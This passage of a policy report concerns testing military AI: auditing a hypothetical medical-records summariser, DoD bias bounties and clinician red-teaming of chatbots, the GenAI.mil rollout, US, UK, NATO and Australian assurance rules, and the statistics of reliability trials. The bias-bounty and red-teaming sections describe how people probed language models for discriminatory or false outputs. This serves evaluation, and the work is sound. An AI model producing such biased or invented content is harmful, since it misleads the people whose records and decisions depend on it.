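Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

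κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two graders who rejected statements at random at these rates would still agree 96.1 per cent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961), or about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The number of invented facts could be from 40 to 120, and a programme could pass or fail depending on whom it hired to grade. The graders probably need clearer rules, for example on whether one visit to a clinic justifies the phrase "history of back pain".

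After they rewrite the rules and a third reviewer settles the remaining disputes, the count is 70 invented statements, or 1.75 per cent. A vendor might advertise that figure, but the 70 statements are spread over 58 summaries, so 29 per cent of the summaries that reach a doctor contain something untrue.

The overall omission rate also hides the worst omissions. The tool leaves out 60 of the 2,000 required facts, or 3 per cent, and most of the 60 may be trivial. But 100 of the files record a drug allergy, and the tool omits it in two of them, so allergies need their own limit. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the tool omits fewer than one allergy in 100, testers would need to test it on about 300 files that record an allergy and find no allergy omissions.

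Testers should give some of the same files to the clerks who write summaries now. If the clerks omit 5 per cent of the required facts, the tool omits fewer than they do, and a commander deciding whether to buy it should know that.

### Tracing a statement to its source

The summariser could print a page reference after each statement. Auditors would then look up a random sample of 400 statements. Suppose the cited page supports 370, another page supports 23, and nothing in the file supports the remaining seven. Wrong references matter even when the statement is true, because a busy officer who looks up two statements and finds neither on the cited page will probably stop checking.

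Auditors should also check whether staff can determine which model wrote an old summary, what instructions it was given and which files it used. Even complete records do not show why the model chose one entry over another, because a page reference shows only where a statement came from.

To test privacy, testers could plant a distinctive false detail in each of 50 files, then have users without access to those files try to get the system to reveal the details. They should also check that a summary for a promotion board leaves out medical details that the board doesn't need.

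| Measure | Result | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between women's and men's summaries | 6 points | 2 points | Fail |
| Required facts omitted | 3% | 5% | Pass |
| Drug allergies omitted | 2 in 100 | 0 in 300 | Fail |
| Summaries with an invented fact | 29% | 5% | Fail |
| Statements that the cited page supports | 92.5% | 98% | Fail |
| Planted details extracted | 0 of 50 | 0 | Pass |

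Some of these failures are easy to fix. Allergies usually have their own field in a medical record, so ordinary software could copy them onto the page without a language model. The invented facts are harder to prevent. The developers may tell the model not to make things up, but only another test would show whether that helped.

Testers could also plant errors in summaries, as they would for drone crews, and record how often personnel officers open the file before deciding.

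### Bias bounties

In software security, a bug bounty is a payment to outsiders who find flaws. In January 2024, CDAO opened a bug bounty for bias to the public, the first of two planned exercises with separate partners, according to HSToday. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) reported that the first exercise ran for about a month and was meant to find unknown risks in large language models, starting with open-source chatbots.

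*Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, by the winner, securingdev, describes how the contest worked. The first 35 people to submit five valid findings qualified for a round with prize money. They typed in plausible but invented DoD tasks and reported any answer that favoured or disadvantaged a legally protected group. The winner submitted 150 findings. Among other things, the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to pick young men for medical research despite being told to choose a diverse group.

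One of the winner's demonstrations shows that the model is consistent, but not that it is biased. When asked to choose three of five people, the model made the same choice ten times in a row, which would almost never happen at random. But a model that always preferred the first three names on a list would do the same. Testers have to swap the candidates' sex or race to learn whether the model is biased. The winner also describes changing one factor while holding the others constant, which is much better evidence.

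The judging was a bigger problem. The organisers had no taxonomy of findings and no clear rules for what counted as bias. They rejected some answers that stereotyped women, because the model had hedged with words such as "likely", and they reversed some decisions when the winner queried a score. The number of findings from such a contest therefore depends heavily on who is judging. A low kappa indicates the same problem in the summariser's test.

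### Red-teaming medical chatbots

CDAO's next published exercise was much closer to the summariser. With the non-profit Humane Intelligence, CDAO had more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts red-team three well-known language models, which means they attacked the models to find weaknesses. They tested the models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, some related to demographics, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025).

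That is about four findings for each participant. An error rate can't be calculated from this, because DoD did not publish how many conversations the participants had or how many findings were confirmed on review. DoD also hid the models' names from participants, which was sensible because people might judge a famous product more kindly. But it did not publish the names afterwards, so a military hospital can't use the released results to choose between products.

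Participants worked with fictional cases, which protected patients' privacy. But invented cases are probably tidier than real files, and a summariser may do worse on several hundred pages of duplicates and contradictory entries. The volunteers were also looking for errors, so their findings are better for identifying kinds of error than for estimating how common each one is.

CDAO planned to turn the exercise's results into benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors and tools, and to write a playbook so that other parts of DoD could run similar exercises. If one clinician found that a model played down women's chest pain, for example, testers could write 500 paired records about chest pain and measure the gap between the model's answers for women and men.

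In February 2024, CDAO also gave Scale AI a one-year contract to produce a framework for testing language models, with evaluation sets for office tasks such as organising the findings of after-action reports, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

### The generative AI toolkit

In December 2024, CDAO released a generative AI version of its Responsible AI Toolkit. It keeps the original's structure and much of its content, and adds new questions and 33 more tools, according to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). The toolkit implements an earlier DoD memorandum on managing the risks of generative AI.

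The most useful addition may be a prescreening guide that helps a team decide whether it needs generative AI. A team that used it for the summariser might realise at the start that allergies should be copied into their own field rather than summarised. But teams still assess themselves, and a team that has already promised its commander a chatbot is unlikely to decide that a database query is enough.

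### GenAI.mil

DoD opened GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial language models, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok models joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A senior official told a conference that by September, 1.7 million of DoD's 3 million personnel had used the portal and about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). That same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from DoD's top AI officer. Both figures are far above the roughly 80,000 people in DoD who used generative AI when the present administration took office.

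Staff can also build agents, which carry out multi-step tasks instead of only answering questions. Building an agent takes no programming skill, and staff can share it with their team for immediate use, according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reported that staff built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks.

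Officials have publicly described mostly security testing. ChatGPT was added after months of it, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). All three companies' models are authorised at Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive unclassified data, and an official cited the same authorisation to Breaking Defense as evidence that the agents were safe to deploy. Security testing is relevant to privacy but not to whether a summary is true. The imaginary summariser could keep every file secure and still leave out allergies.

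Robert Malpass, a deputy head of CDAO, praised a test team that was working on "how to evaluate the safety, the trust, the reliability" of work that involves AI. His wording suggests that the team was still developing its methods in April 2026, when staff had already used agents more than a million times. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, had warned in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks* that proper testing takes significantly longer than DoD's contracts with AI companies allowed.

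DoD relies on users to catch errors and, according to Joint Base San Antonio, shows them a reminder to double-check everything. Some may not know what to check. An official complained in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) that Gemini drew on stored web pages unless the user changed a setting, and that nobody had trained people to change it. By June 2026, GenAI.mil had 1.5 million users, and 50,000 people had signed up for training, which had a waiting list (DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026)).

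At launch, DoD banned users from uploading personal data, so the records summariser would have broken the rules. But people told DefenseScoop that staff used the portal for performance reviews and awards packages, which are hard to write without information about a named person. Either some users ignored the ban or they removed the names, which can leave other clues to sex or race.

Nobody could give every agent the full test described above. If two graders each spent 30 seconds on each of 4,000 statements, they would need about 67 hours between them, and by mid-April the average agent had run only about 11 times. The obvious alternative is automated testing, such as Promptfoo's *DoD AI Ethical Principles*, a commercial test suite with attacks for each of the five principles. Under "equitable" it tests for bias by age, disability, gender and race, and under "traceable" it looks for invented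 claims and bad source references.

A unit could run such a suite overnight and catch crude faults. But the labels are a little misleading, because prompting a model can't reveal whether DoD's staff understand it or whether its developers took steps against bias. A general test of gender bias may also miss a problem that appears only in long medical files.

### Do the civilian rules apply to DoD?

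The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued rules for federal agencies' use of AI in April 2025, in memorandum M-25-21. Agencies must identify "high-impact" uses, such as those that could affect people's privacy or access to certain benefits and services. Before deploying one, they must complete an impact assessment and follow minimum risk practices, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Those practices include testing before deployment and a way for people to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement after a written risk assessment, but must tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

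DoD is not exempt as a department. However, the rules exclude AI that is a component of a national security system, as Thomson Reuters' *OMB issues first Trump 2.0 era requirements* (2025) explains. The legal definition covers systems for intelligence, command and weapons, among others, but leaves out routine business applications, including personnel management, unless they handle classified information.

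| Rule | Summariser on an unclassified network | Same tool on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| The five principles | Applies | Applies |
| OMB's tests and impact assessment, if high-impact | Appears to apply | Does not apply |
| Certain public lists of AI uses | DoD is exempt | DoD is exempt |

The soldier described in the file faces the same risk in both columns. This matters because Harper reports that DoD plans to extend its commercial models to secret and top-secret networks. The exemption from public lists makes it harder for outsiders to see which tools DoD considers high-impact. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also excused DoD from certifying its common uses of off-the-shelf commercial AI.

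Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Even on an unclassified network, a personnel office could argue that its system doesn't meet this definition because officers make the decisions and the summary only helps them. Testers can check this by counting how often officers open the full file. If they open it in only five cases out of 100, the summary is the principal basis for most of their decisions, whatever the office's written policy is.

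An October 2024 memorandum from President Biden set separate rules for national security systems. The accompanying framework banned some uses of AI, listed high-impact ones and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the privacy group EPIC. NSPM-11 replaced the memorandum in June 2026, and EPIC objects that it contains no such framework.

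This is a fair criticism of the text, but Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* points out that NSPM-11 also orders a new policy on AI in national security systems. Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, says the policy must be in line with M-25-21 and is due within 90 days, or by early September. A policy that copied OMB's minimum practices would close most of the gap between the two columns.

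In January 2025, DoD said its two medical chatbot uses would follow all the risk practices required by Biden's memorandum if they fell under it when fielded. The White House has since rescinded the memorandum.

### Should low-stakes uses get lighter tests?

In June 2026, Emil Michael, DoD's chief technology officer, compared GenAI.mil to a web browser. He argued that staff could misuse either one and that DoD has policies against such misuse. He is right about much office work. If a model drafts a poor job description, the employee using it can fix it in a minute, and months of testing would take more time than fixing the errors.

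The comparison is less convincing for text about people. A browser displays a page that someone else wrote, while a language model may produce a new, false statement about a particular soldier in the same confident style as its true ones. Even a low error rate could also produce many harmful documents. If half a million people each produced one document a day and one document in 1,000 contained a harmful error, there would be 500 such documents daily.

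It would make sense to base the level of testing on how people use the system's output. The tiers below are an illustration, not DoD policy.

| Use of the output | Example | Reasonable test |
|---|---|---|
| The author can easily see and correct errors | Job description, travel form | Automated suite and occasional spot checks |
| It describes a person, and a reader checks the sources | Awards package | Paired records and a sample audit |
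| Someone relies on it for a decision about rights, health or safety | Fitness to deploy, promotion | The full test, with planted errors for readers |

The main weakness of tiers is that uses change. A clerk may build an agent to shorten travel reports, share it with the office and find a month later that a colleague is using it on medical files. Checking the code would not reveal the new use, because the software is identical. DoD could reduce this risk by limiting which files an agent can open until it has passed the tests for the next tier.

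### From office work to operations

Routine tools can also influence military decisions. If injuries prevent 60 soldiers in a battalion of 600 from deploying, and the summariser omits the relevant injury for six of them, the commander's readiness report will list 546 deployable soldiers instead of 540. This error hardly matters unless several of the six are medics whom a planner has counted on to evacuate casualties.

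Staff already use GenAI.mil for this kind of work. Breaking Defense reports that some of the most popular agents draft staff estimates of what an operation will require. Military users have also asked whether to let the models write safety worksheets for rifle ranges or weather analyses for drone flights, and who would be to blame if an error killed someone.

Michael said in June that specialists still develop target lists "independent of AI", but that independence may be hard to preserve. Other agents on the portal analyse imagery and write a report describing it, which is similar to the vehicle marker's job. DoD's manual would require a test plan with accuracy metrics for the marker but not for the agent, because the agent is generative AI. If an analyst pastes the agent's description of a farm truck into an intelligence report, the people choosing targets may read it without knowing where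 it came from. If AI-drafted text kept a label when staff copied it, those readers would at least know to check the original image.

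## How have other militaries approached the same problem?

British forces already have a rule of that kind. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, requires staff to state clearly on documents and images that they used AI to produce them. An analyst who pasted a language model's description of a farm truck into an intelligence report would have to label it. The directive exempts common office tools only if the resulting material is low-risk.

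The United Kingdom, NATO and Australia have all set out ethical ideas for military AI that resemble DoD's five principles. They differ more in who must show that a system follows those ideas, what evidence that person needs, and whether anyone outside the programme checks it.

### Similar principles

The UK Ministry of Defence set out its AI principles in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). NATO's members committed themselves to six principles of responsible use in the alliance's AI strategy (NATO, 2022). Australia's best-known equivalent came out of a 2019 workshop in Canberra, attended by 104 people from 45 organisations. In *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020) sorted the participants' ideas into five "facets", each a broad area of inquiry with its own question, such as how people control the AI. They chose facets because the participants had noticed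 that existing lists of principles could contradict one another.

| DoD | United Kingdom | NATO | Australian workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Responsibility | Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility |
| Equitable | Bias and harm mitigation | Bias mitigation | No separate facet |
| Traceable | Understanding | Explainability and traceability | Traceability |
| Reliable | Reliability | Reliability | Trust |
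| Governable | Human control, as part of responsibility | Governability | Governance |
| No counterpart | Human-centricity | Lawfulness | Law |

Human-centricity is the main British addition. A project team must identify everyone the system affects, including the targets of military action, and assess what it could do to each group. The MOD lists factors to consider, from physical harm to access to food. For the vehicle marker, the team would list farmers before anyone had measured false alarms. DoD's principles don't require a list of affected people, and a tester who hasn't thought of farmers is unlikely to count false alarms involving their trucks.

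The MOD also concedes that nobody may be able to explain in human terms why a neural network reached a particular decision. It concludes that this makes testing more important, because testers can still measure the system's performance and risk. This is a narrower kind of understanding than the word usually implies, since a crew could know that the marker mislabels one civilian truck in 20 without knowing why it mislabelled a particular truck.

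The British text has no separate principle about switching a system off. But if a system in use behaves unacceptably, "including on ethical grounds", staff must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. A tester could check an off switch by timing a crew as they press it. To check the withdrawal rule, the tester would have to find out who can ground the marker and how long the order takes to reach every unit.

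### Approval by level of risk

The DoD manual on operational testing excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning. The UK Ministry of Defence lists both as examples of what its directive JSP 936 covers, including language models used in personnel work. The same directive would therefore cover both the records summariser and the vehicle marker.

A team must assess a project's ethical risks at the start, and again whenever a material change suggests a different level of risk. It rates them by likelihood and impact, and the rating determines who has to approve the project. The organisation in charge, such as the Army, can approve projects with minor or moderate risks. Projects with major risks need approval from a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments, and those with critical risks need approval from the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the MOD's top civil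 servants, or in exceptional cases from ministers.

The US Department of Defense's senior review covers only autonomous weapons, so software that marks possible targets from an unarmed drone is never reviewed this way. In Britain, the same software could go to a minister if its false labels might get enough people killed. The British test seems better, since a farmer wrongly marked as a target is in the same danger whether or not the drone is armed.

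The rating's weakness is that it covers only the risk that remains when safeguards are "in place and working as intended". If a team assumes that crews will reject most of the marker's false labels, it may rate the risk as moderate and approve the marker locally. Only a trial with planted errors could test that assumption, but the team makes its first rating before any crew has flown.

Each large organisation within the UK Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must send the Second Permanent Secretary a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. Seventeen organisations had such an officer by October 2025, including the Royal Navy and the Oil and Pipeline Agency, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The officers make sure that their organisation has people and procedures for testing and certifying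 systems, but do not do this work themselves. A statement could therefore describe the procedures accurately without reporting how often a particular system goes wrong.

### What evidence the British rules demand

In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" a recommended one. The compulsory requirements for testing are fairly demanding. A team must:

- show that the AI works throughout its operational design domain (the range of conditions it was built for), including at the edges;
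- show that it behaves safely when it meets something outside that range;
- keep separate data for training, testing and verification;
- check after each update that the AI can still do what it did before;
- monitor both the AI's performance and its surroundings once it is in use.

The MOD intends a separate team to use the verification data, much as the DoD keeps one dataset secret from developers. But the MOD only recommends collecting those data separately "where possible", and a project may instead split one dataset into three. If all the footage came from one week of flights over one desert, the second team would confirm the developers' results without learning how the system performs over forests.

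The MOD sets no pass marks, so teams must set their own performance targets and reach them with a degree of confidence that suits the risk. For AI that replaces an existing method, the MOD suggests showing that the new system is "Globally At Least Equivalent" to the old one. This gives testers a threshold they might otherwise lack, but a system can match the old method overall and still do worse in some respects. The marker in the invented crew trial would pass on its total of wrongly reported civilian vehicles, although crews were far more likely to report a truck that it had falsely labelled. Testers applying the principle on bias and harm ought to catch this if they break the total down.

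The MOD also didn't expect every team to meet the compulsory requirements immediately. In a cover note, it described the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the tools teams needed were still in development. It said teams that couldn't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they would comply later.

In November 2025, the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) announced a platform on which suppliers can try out their models on defence tasks, up to 100 at a time (*Launching the AI Model Arena*). It went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*, and in September the Defence AI Centre was using it for a competition on AI-enabled swarming. The platform scores performance, reliability, robustness and security, all of which belong to the reliability principle. A model could therefore come first without anyone checking for bias or what operators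 understand. The MOD plans fuller tests before deployment, which would have to cover the other four principles.

The Defence AI Centre also published a handbook for practitioners in 2026. The law firm Burges Salmon considers it an important indication of how the MOD expects suppliers to provide evidence under JSP 936.

### Does anyone outside the programme check?

The MOD recommends, but does not require, an ethics manager and some form of independent ethics assurance for large or risky projects. The manager may be someone who already handles safety or quality on the project.

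The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) summarised the first round of yearly statements in October 2025. It described its progress as "at a formative stage" and reported that every organisation had raised the shortage of qualified people in its statement. It also concluded that each organisation's level of governance matched the amount of AI it used. This may be true, but the evidence comes from the organisations' own accounts, and the MOD published no results for any system that would let a reader check.

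An ethics panel that includes outsiders has advised the UK Ministry of Defence since 2021. The outsiders have included academics, an engineer from the arms company BAE Systems and the director of Article 36, an organisation that campaigns against harm from weapons. The panel has no power to make decisions, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel*, so it can criticise a policy but can't delay a project.

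The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that members asked to meet more often when they met in December 2025, ten months after their previous meeting. Officials told them that the ministry wanted to refresh its 2022 approach while reaffirming its commitment to ethical principles. Members wanted more attention to the ethical risks of not using AI, which resembled Secretary Hegseth's argument about delay. They also wanted better ways for people to disagree with a machine. Evaluators could easily test this by comparing the steps and seconds a drone crew needs to reject the machine's label with those it needs to accept one.

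Compulsory outside checks might be hard to staff. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, report that various factors limit both the supply of AI assurance services and the demand for them. Making these checks compulsory would raise demand, but programmes might at first have to wait for the few qualified assessors. The MOD promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026.

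### NATO's certification standard

NATO's six principles apply to AI that the alliance and its members develop or consider for deployment. In October 2022, NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help put the principles into practice. The board is a forum for the members, which do most of the building, buying and testing.

In February 2023 the board began work on a certification standard that would help companies and institutions show that new AI projects comply with international law and NATO's values. It was due by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence still described the standard and the board's guidance on managing risk as under development. NATO's revised AI strategy, published in July 2024, also called for an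 alliance-wide network for testing AI.

A single certificate would save a lot of duplicated work. Before British forces use AI from another country, a senior officer must be satisfied that it meets UK policy, and this requirement includes a statement of ethical assurance. If every ally had the same rule, the maker of the vehicle marker might have to answer the same questions about its training data more than 30 times.

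A NATO certificate would show much less about how the marker behaves in use, because the base rate of military vehicles varies by province. The MOD refuses to publish a list of systems approved under its own policy for a similar reason. Compliance depends on how a team builds and uses a system, and it can be lost at any point in the system's life. A NATO certificate would have to specify the conditions it covers, and members would still have to test under other conditions.

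### An ethics assessment of Athena AI

The Australian work includes a detailed public account of an ethics process applied to a real system, Athena AI. This software looks for people and things that soldiers may not attack, such as non-combatants, people who are injured or surrendering, and protected symbols. It alerts an operator, who makes the decision. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), a case study with the same title as the workshop report, explains how the developers carried out the process.

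The project began in 2018. The small company that makes the software, also called Athena AI, employed former military personnel and worked with Trusted Autonomous Systems, a government-funded research centre. Philosophers, military ethicists, legal researchers and defence scientists joined them. The team made "improved ethical decision making" one of its core technical measures of success, which gave the engineers a reason to care about it. The team then took four steps.

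1. A former military lawyer wrote scenarios in which someone has to make a hard decision with limited intelligence, and academics, defence scientists and people from industry reviewed them. The developers used the scenarios to design the screen and the rules behind it.
2. In workshops, lawyers, ethicists and specialists in human factors discussed how AI could help soldiers follow the law of war, and what that would look like in code. They produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The team reviews it every six months in light of the network's performance, changes in the law and comments from weapons reviewers.
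3. Engineers, other staff and military personnel worked through the Data Ethics Canvas, a set of questions from the Open Data Institute. They asked what would happen if the data were biased or the system mislabelled something, and how they could prevent the harm.
4. They entered the risks in a matrix that gives each one an action, a person responsible and a date. At every milestone they check whether a risk has been dealt with, has disappeared because of a design choice, or needs watching.

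The process changed the software and the plans for using it. The team added to the AI's training to reduce ethical risks. It also made every network traceable to its training data, settings and results on footage not used in training. Users can see the AI's confidence level and how likely a blast is to cause damage. The team also concluded that operators and commanders need training in when to trust the AI and when to cross-check it.

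By DoD's standards this is good evidence about people's conduct, because it shows deliberate steps against bias, which the "equitable" principle requires, and records that an auditor could follow. It is weak evidence about the software. Roberson and colleagues do not publish the matrix or any error rates, so a reader can't tell whether the changes reduced any risk. They were also not outside assessors, since Bornstein worked for Athena AI and four of the other five authors worked for the research centre. Most of the testing had not yet been done, including an independent study by defence scientists of how people perform with the system.

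Testers should pay particular attention to the protected people Athena AI fails to flag, because an operator may take the lack of an alert to mean that nobody nearby is protected. Suppose operators without the software overlook 20 of every 100 protected people. With it, they notice everyone it flags but overlook 80 per cent of those it misses. If the software misses five people in 100, operators overlook four. If it misses 25, they overlook 20, the same number as without it. A high score on stored footage would not show whether the software reduces the number of people overlooked, because that also depends on what operators do when no alert appears.

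The Defence Science and Technology Group's *Case Study* applies the Australian method to a command and control system that exists only on paper. Researchers from the government, the defence department and the Australian National University explored the ethical risks of combining several autonomous functions. Changing a design costs least at this stage, but there is no system yet to test.

The workshop report doesn't oblige Australian developers to follow the method, and Devitt and colleagues state that it does not represent an official defence position. They offered a checklist, the risk matrix and, for riskier projects, a legal and ethical assurance plan to be written by the contractor. The plan might be the most useful of the three, because it would give officials material for their legal review of a weapon while the design could still change. In 2020 the tools were under internal review,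 and the department had not yet considered the plan for its contracts. The Australian government's general policy on using AI responsibly doesn't bind defence projects either, because it excludes the defence portfolio.

### What states have promised one another

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023. By that November, 47 states had endorsed it, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, published by DoD's news service.

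One of the declaration's ten measures says that states should rigorously test the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI, within well-defined uses and throughout its life. If a system keeps learning, they should also make sure it doesn't lose critical safety features. Another measure calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch a system off. The two measures are very close to DoD's "reliable" and "governable" principles, so the endorsing states have in effect backed much of the American wording.

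States that endorsed the Political Declaration remain bound by the law of war but took on no new legal obligations. The State Department called the measures "non-legally binding guidelines", according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI*. Endorsing states carry them out through meetings of experts, shared practices and help for countries with less experience, as UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* describes. Nobody inspects the tests, and there is no minimum standard for them, so a state could test its vehicle-marking system on only ten photographs and describe the test as rigorous.

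Later summits on military AI have also produced only non-binding agreements. About 60 countries supported a blueprint for action in Seoul in 2024. In February 2026, at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration that stressed risk assessments and robust testing, Reuters reported. The United States and China did not sign. This may matter little in practice because the declaration was non-binding, but it suggests that a binding agreement on testing is a long way off.

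### How DoD's approach compares

DoD could usefully copy the British approval levels, which apply to office software as well as weapons. For example, a tool that summarises medical records and might leave out drug allergies would need senior approval if its risk rating was high enough. The UK Ministry of Defence also requires clear ways for people to seek redress where AI may affect their well-being, while the White House's rules on appeals cover only some of DoD's tools.

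Athena AI's matrix would add less, because teams using DoD's Responsible AI Toolkit are already asked to write down each concern and how they will deal with it. Australia's advantage is that the developers published an account of what they did. A DoD programme could do the same for an unclassified tool at little cost.

DoD is ahead in the testing itself, with independent test agencies and a director who reports to Congress on their work. JSP 936 creates no equivalent office, and the yearly statements go to an official inside the MOD. British forces may well run trials as demanding as the American ones, since the directive refers repeatedly to unpublished MOD policies. But outsiders can read DoD's manual and see what a test of the vehicle marker should contain. Britain is ahead on the records summariser, because only the British requirements for testing and monitoring cover generative AI.

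## Can every deployed instance be verified before use?

The British directive JSP 936 and DoD's manuals require testing, but neither specifies how many trials to run or how far a result from one aircraft or office applies to another. Testers can show that one system in one setting meets a modest standard, but they can't repeat this for every system, setting and update, so they have to choose which results to apply to untested cases.

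### Five meanings of "instance"

A demand to verify every deployed instance could mean at least five things. The examples use the vehicle marker and the records summariser.

| What counts as an instance | Example | How far earlier test results carry over |
|---|---|---|
| A physical copy | The 41st of 200 identical drones with the marker | Almost fully, if its software and camera match the tested drone's |
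| A model version | The marker after its June retraining | Partly, because retraining can change any output |
| A model built into a platform | The same network on a drone with a different camera | Partly, because the network receives different images |
| A configuration or prompt | The summariser with a new instruction to write half a page | Partly, because a shorter summary may leave out an allergy |
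| A use case | The summariser moved from travel claims to promotion files | Very little |

Identical copies of software can share test results because they have the same faults from the first day. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* contrasts this with machine parts, which wear out at different times. If the marker mistakes a certain hay baler for artillery on one drone, it will make the same mistake on the other 199 whenever they send it the same image.

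Test results from one setting are weaker evidence about how a system will behave in another, even if the software stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observe that people talk about the reliability of a program when they mean its reliability in one environment. The same operating system may fail far more often at one site than at another. Who uses the system also matters, since a doctor may notice that a medical summary omits an allergy when a clerk would not.

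Researchers who assess self-driving cars divide operating conditions very finely. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) tie their evidence to an "operational slice", such as a city junction with traffic lights, in dry daylight, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with version 5.2 of the software. A different speed band is a different slice. By this standard, even the vehicle marker would have hundreds of instances.

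### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of its uses. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A run without failures is good evidence against any value of *p* that would make such a run unlikely. If testers count a 5 per cent chance as unlikely, they solve (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and get:

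*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. For large *n* it is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the same rule used earlier for the marker's false alarms.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |

A programme could probably run 2,995 trials once. But suppose developers update the marker every month, and it will fly in five regions, in four kinds of weather, at three times of day and at two altitudes, which makes 120 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in each combination after each update would take 2,995 × 120 × 12, or about 4.3 million trials a year. At one trial a minute, day and night, a test range would need more than eight years to complete them.

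If DoD only wants to know the average failure rate, 2,995 trials are enough in total, rather than for every combination, provided testers spread them in proportion to the conditions crews will meet. But that leaves about 25 trials for each combination, and 25 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 11 per cent in that combination.

An average can also hide the kind of failure the equitable principle covers. If 2 per cent of flights are over one district, and the marker fails one time in 20 there but never elsewhere, its overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000.

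Each claim also needs its own count of tests. The same 2,995 encounters could show that the marker rarely mislabels trucks but not whether crews can switch it off. For claims about people, 1 in 1,000 is usually the wrong standard, since even the fairly careful crews in the invented trial accepted one false label in ten.

### Good systems fail and bad ones pass

The 5 per cent chance of a lucky run matters more when DoD tests many systems. If all 378 of its AI uses had a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, and each went through 2,995 trials, about 19 would still pass. Similarly, a system with that failure rate, retested every month with fresh trials, would have a 46 per cent chance of passing at least once within a year.

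The test can also fail good systems. A marker that fails once in 10,000 times, ten times better than the standard, has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 2,995 trials. Over 120 combinations, it would fail the test in about 31. Testers could allow one failure and increase the number of trials by more than half, to about 4,740. A system at the limit would still pass only 5 per cent of the time, and the good marker would fail only 8 per cent of the time.

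All these figures assume that one trial's result does not affect the next, which is often false for drone video. If fog confuses the marker about one truck in a convoy, it will probably confuse it about the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with a second number, *λ*, for the probability that a failure follows a failure. In this model the chance of *n* clean trials is:

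(1 − *p*) × (1 − (1 − *λ*)*p*/(1 − *p*))^(*n* − 1)

If *λ* equals *p*, trials are independent and the formula reduces to the earlier one. Suppose instead that the marker fails once in 1,000 times overall but *λ* is 0.9, so failures come in runs of ten on average. Its chance of passing 2,995 trials rises from 5 to 74 per cent. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make reliability claims "extremely optimistic". Testers can reduce the problem by counting a whole flight as one trial, but they would then need 2,995 flights.

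### Failures too rare to find by testing

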